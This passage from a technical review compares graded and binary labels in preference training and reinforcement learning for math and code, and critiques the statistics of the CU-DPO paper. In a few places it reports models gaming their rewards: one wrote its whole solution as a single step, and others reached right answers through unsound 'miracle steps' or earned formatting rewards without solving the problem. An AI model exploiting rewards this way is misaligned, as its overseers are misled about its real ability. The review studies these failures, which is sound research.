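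The binary baseline is also weak. In 2024, Pang and colleagues gained 26 points on GSM8K over four rounds with right-or-wrong labels and an extra supervised loss on the chosen solutions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) justifies the extra loss on the grounds that DPO can teach a model to tell right solutions from wrong ones without teaching it to write the right ones. The starting models differ too much to compare the 26-point gain with CU-DPO's six-point gain. But Mohsin and colleagues didn't test a binary recipe with new samples each round and a supervised loss, which might have narrowed the gap.

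### The comparison with Step-DPO

CU-DPO beat Step-DPO in all 21 combinations, including a 3.0-point lead for DeepSeek-R1 on DeepMath. Step-DPO applies binary labels to single steps, and it beat ordinary binary DPO by 1.5 points on the same test. Labeling single steps therefore helped somewhat, even without grades.

The two methods didn't have equal data. For Step-DPO, Mohsin and colleagues describe generating one step-by-step solution per problem and labelling its steps with a Math-Shepherd model. CU-DPO used eight solutions per problem and the repairs. The full CU-DPO method did better than this version of Step-DPO, but this result doesn't show how the two would compare with the same number of solutions.

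Applying Step-DPO after CU-DPO added another 2.1 to 2.5 points for DeepSeek-R1. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that CU-DPO corrects the choice of approach and Step-DPO corrects the execution of single steps. That is plausible, since Step-DPO compares steps that follow the same opening and so never compares two approaches. But the combined model also had a third stage of training. A control with the same amount of extra ordinary DPO would show how much of the improvement came from the step labels.

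The CU-DPO paper supports its conclusion by dividing the 450 problems according to how much the choice of strategy changed the score. CU-DPO led Step-DPO by 8.3 points on the 263 problems where the choice mattered most and by 2.4 points on the rest. However, CU-DPO was trained on several solutions to each of these problems, so the breakdown may partly measure memorization.

### The data-scaling test

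One experiment comes closer to isolating the label. Mohsin and colleagues trained binary DPO and CU-DPO on equal shares of the second-phase data and measured each model's win rate on held-out preference comparisons. The results for DeepSeek-R1, in per cent, were:

| Share of data | Binary DPO | CU-DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46.8 | 45.6 | −1.2 |
| 50% | 50.7 | 52.6 | +1.9 |
| 75% | 53.9 | 56.1 | +2.2 |
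| 100% | 56.4 | 58.9 | +2.5 |

Qwen3 and Gemma 2 showed the same pattern, with binary labels ahead by 0.8 points when trained on a quarter of the data and behind by 2.2 or 2.3 points when trained on all of it. With equal amounts of data, CU-DPO's advantage is about half its lead on the accuracy tests. But the two results use different measures, so graded labels don't necessarily explain half of that lead. A model can also win more preference comparisons without solving more problems.

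It is unclear how the two runs differed. If both used the same pairs and the published loss, they would be the same experiment. CU-DPO may have already been through the first phase, or may have weighted its loss by the score, as the overview figure suggests. Or binary DPO may have dropped pairs in which both solutions were right or both were wrong, because the paper says elsewhere that binary DPO can't learn from such pairs.

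The trend also fits poorly with the theory. If scores reduce the number of labels a model needs, they should help most when data are scarce. They did in several of the dialogue experiments, but here binary labels did better at the smallest size. Mohsin and colleagues argue that binary labels give stronger gradients, while scores need enough data for calibration. A quarter of the data is 670 pairs, and a difference of 1.2 points may be noise. The paper doesn't report the number of comparisons. If each method had its own random sample, even the 2.5-point difference would need about 3,200 comparisons per method to reach two standard errors. Fewer would be enough if both methods were evaluated on the same ones.

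### Problems with the reported figures

Mohsin and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for CU-DPO's lead over binary DPO in all 21 combinations. Those values don't follow from their test. A paired test on three seeds has two degrees of freedom, for which the two-sided p-value of a statistic t is

p = 1 − t/√(t² + 2),

or roughly 1/t² when t is large. The reported t values run from 14.6 to 18.6, so p lies between 0.003 and 0.005. A p-value of 0.0001 would require a t of about 100. The paper lowers its threshold to 0.05/21 = 0.0024 to allow for 21 tests, and none of the corrected values meets it. One-sided tests would halve them and bring all 21 just under the threshold.

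More seeds would easily fix that problem, but the baseline scores are harder to explain. The paper describes each one as a single deterministic run, and a run on 150 problems can only produce multiples of 1/150. For example, 96 right answers make 64.0% and 97 make 64.7%, so 64.2% is impossible. Only one of the 21 baseline scores, 5.3%, is possible. The test may have had a different number of problems, or the scores may be averages that the paper doesn't mention.

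The 21 gains over binary DPO are also surprisingly uniform, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. With 150 problems per test, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of at least about one point. The models were tested on the same problems, which could make their gains more alike, but a model that solves 4% of a collection and one that solves 39% are unlikely to improve on the same problems.

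Some figures disagree between tables:

- CU-DPO's accuracy on GSM8K is 72.3% or 73.1% for DeepSeek-R1, and 55.4% or 56.8% for Gemma 2.
- Binary DPO's accuracy on DeepMath is 27.8% or 27.2% for Gemma 2.
- Qwen3's lead on HumanEval is 2.9 points in the text and 3.9 in the table.

These disagreements don't change which method ranks first. Together with the impossible baselines, they are a good reason to wait for a replication before relying on the exact size of any gain.

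### Other grades in preference training

Ma and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they trained on the same mathematics pairs with and without weights. The weights grade the problem and not the error, however. If the model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts, each of its pairs gets a weight of about

w = 1 + (wrong attempts / right attempts)/16.

A problem that the model solves half the time gets a weight of 1.06, and one that it solves only once gets 1.94. Two preference pairs from the same problem, such as A over B and A over C, would have the same weight. With ordinary DPO, adding the weights raised three models' MATH-500 scores by 0.8, 1.8 and 1.0 points, or four, nine and five more problems solved. On GSM8K, the average change over all twelve comparisons was 0.15 points, about two of the 1,319 problems. A small effect is unsurprising, since most weights are close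 to 1 unless the model nearly always fails.

Partial scores can also supply pairs where a strict rule finds none. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) trains a model to write both programs and their tests, and applies DPO to the results. The strict rule requires the chosen program to pass every test, and in the first round only 45% of examples had such a program. Accepting any program above a lower pass rate, as long as it scored higher than the rejected one, produced more pairs. But a badly chosen cut-off significantly reduced accuracy despite the extra data. When the model writes the tests, a failure can mean that the test is wrong, so a partial pass rate is an uncertain grade for both the program and the tests.

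Zhang and colleagues report the most consistent benefit from weighting by score gap. Their reward-weighted loss beat unweighted preference optimization on four kinds of selection problem, including choosing items for a knapsack of limited capacity. Graded labels suit these problems because each solution has an exact score and the final test uses the same score, so a nearly optimal solution is nearly as good as an optimal one. A mathematics test that counts only right answers gives no credit for a nearly correct one.

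Grades also help with choosing among finished solutions. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) used judges to pick the best of up to 16 proofs. A judge that scored proofs from 0 to 7 picked much better ones than a judge that only marked them correct or incorrect, which couldn't rank the proofs it accepted. The best of the judges that gave scores picked proofs that averaged 4.14 out of 7. The paper doesn't test training, but a developer could use such a judge to pick the chosen solutions for training with binary labels.

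### Partial credit in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers more controlled comparisons, because a developer can change the reward and nothing else. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples a group of solutions to one problem and gives each an advantage. The advantage is the solution's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of solutions with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

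The table applies this to the tank problem, first with all three solutions in the group and then with only B and C.

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Score U | 1.28 | −0.12 | −1.16 |
| Right or wrong, without A | – | 0 | 0 |
| Score U, without A | – | 1 | −1 |

With right-or-wrong rewards, B and C get the same penalty, and the model learns nothing from a group without a right solution. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) addresses the second problem by ranking wrong solutions by the probability the model assigns them. The scores solve both problems, but in the last row the model learns to write B, a wrong answer, more often. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the advantages there 1 and −1, whatever the size of the score gap.

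For code, the share of tests passed is a ready-made grade. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses it as the reward, so a program that passes 4 of 16 tests receives a reward of 0.25. The rationale is that many programs are largely correct and fail only in unusual cases. For mathematics, the paper keeps a right-or-wrong reward.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning directly in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models with each kind of reward and kept the other settings fixed. They also tried RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows results on 403 test problems as percentages. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 programs passes every test.

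| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all or nothing | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, all or nothing | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early training of DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO, but by the end, pass@1 was about the same as with all-or-nothing rewards or lower, and pass@16 was lower in all four comparisons. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing rewards after a third of the training.

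Partial grades were plentiful enough, since nearly half the programs in groups with differing rewards had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues took 392 problems for which no sampled program passed every test and applied one small update based on partial credit. The update hardly changed the probability of a known correct program.

DeepSeek-R1 then sorted the failed programs into those that needed a small fix and those with an unsuitable approach. Both kinds occurred for 318 problems. On 116 of these, the best unsuitable program passed more tests than the best fixable one. In one example, a program that multiplied enormous numbers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program with a better method but a logical error passed fewer. On 57% of the 392 problems, training raised the probability of an unsuitable program and lowered that of a fixable one. The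 updates from different programs then partly cancelled each other out.

This is strong evidence against using the share of tests passed as a grade, but weaker evidence against grading in general, because a score that reliably ranked fixable programs first would avoid these reversals. The sorting relied on an LLM judge, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The nearest equivalent for mathematics is partial credit for a numerical answer close to the right one. *CADENCE* (2026) gives this kind of credit and reports that the share of solutions with a reward above a small threshold rose from 49% to 55%. On the tank problem, B would earn more than C because its answer, 26, is closer to the correct answer, 24. But a guess of 25 with no working would earn more than B, and a solution with a misplaced decimal point would earn nothing.

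*Physics-R1* (2026) compares a right-or-wrong reward for physics problems with a five-component one and recommends the simpler one. Some components rewarded formatting that a model could produce without solving the problem. The paper also argues that right-or-wrong rewards vary most within a group. For rewards between 0 and 1 with average m, the variance is at most m(1 − m) and reaches this limit only when every reward is 0 or 1. This argument is weaker for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so gives every reward scheme the same spread.

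Treating all errors alike can be fairly effective too. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates the effect of rewarding right solutions from that of penalizing wrong ones. Penalizing wrong solutions improved pass@k across the range of k, even though every wrong solution received the same penalty. The paper attributes this to probability moving from wrong solutions to others that were already plausible under the model. In the tank problem, lowering the probability of B would then raise the probability of A if A was the model's next most likely answer.

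### Rubric rewards

Rubrics can grade reasoning that tests and answer keys can't, and some experiments with them are more favourable. In *APTER*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 5,000 mathematics problems. They compared a right-or-wrong reward with one based on the weighted share of rubric criteria that a larger model judged a solution to meet. The table shows accuracy in per cent. AIME is an American competition, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems.

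| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 89.2 | 37.8 | 58.7 | 61.9 |
| Five general criteria | 87.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 61.6 |
| Rubrics from an earlier dataset | 89.7 | 33.0 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| Expert-based rubrics, first draft | 86.9 | 36.7 | 56.1 | 59.9 |
| Expert-based rubrics, revised | 90.9 | 41.6 | 59.0 | 63.8 |

Only the last rubric reward beat the right-or-wrong reward on average. To make these rubrics, Wang and colleagues had doctoral students write 103 general criteria for mathematics. Language models then selected the relevant ones for each problem, turned them into specific checks and revised the wording. The same process without the revision lost 3.9 points. The five general criteria, which include accuracy and logical coherence, most resemble what CU-DPO's judge grades. They did slightly worse than the right-or-wrong reward.

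Most of the two-point average gain comes from AIME, where the 3.9-point gain is little more than one problem in 30. These seem to be single runs, so repeating them could change the order of the closest rewards. The judge was also much newer than the model being trained, so part of the gain may come from the judge's knowledge of mathematics.

The rubrics in the third row come from *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reports better results with them. Qwen3 8B averaged 67.3% with a standard reinforcement learning method, about 69.0% with rubric scores for whole solutions, and 72.5% when each criterion was applied to the step it concerned. Applying the scores to steps added roughly twice as much accuracy as introducing them. However, the step-level method was fragile. When the step scores were not normalized, accuracy fell to 56.8% and the model wrote its whole solution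 as a single step.

Rubrics can also make reasoning sounder, which pass@1 doesn't measure. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning. Training with rubric rewards cut "miracle steps", which are jumps to the answer without a valid derivation, from 175 to 50. It also halved the number of solutions that ignored a condition for using a method. Irrelevant results rose from 67 to 118, which the paper attributes to longer and more detailed solutions. An answer key would have accepted all of these solutions, so a developer who cares about sound reasoning needs a label that distinguishes among solutions with right answers as well as among those with wrong ones.
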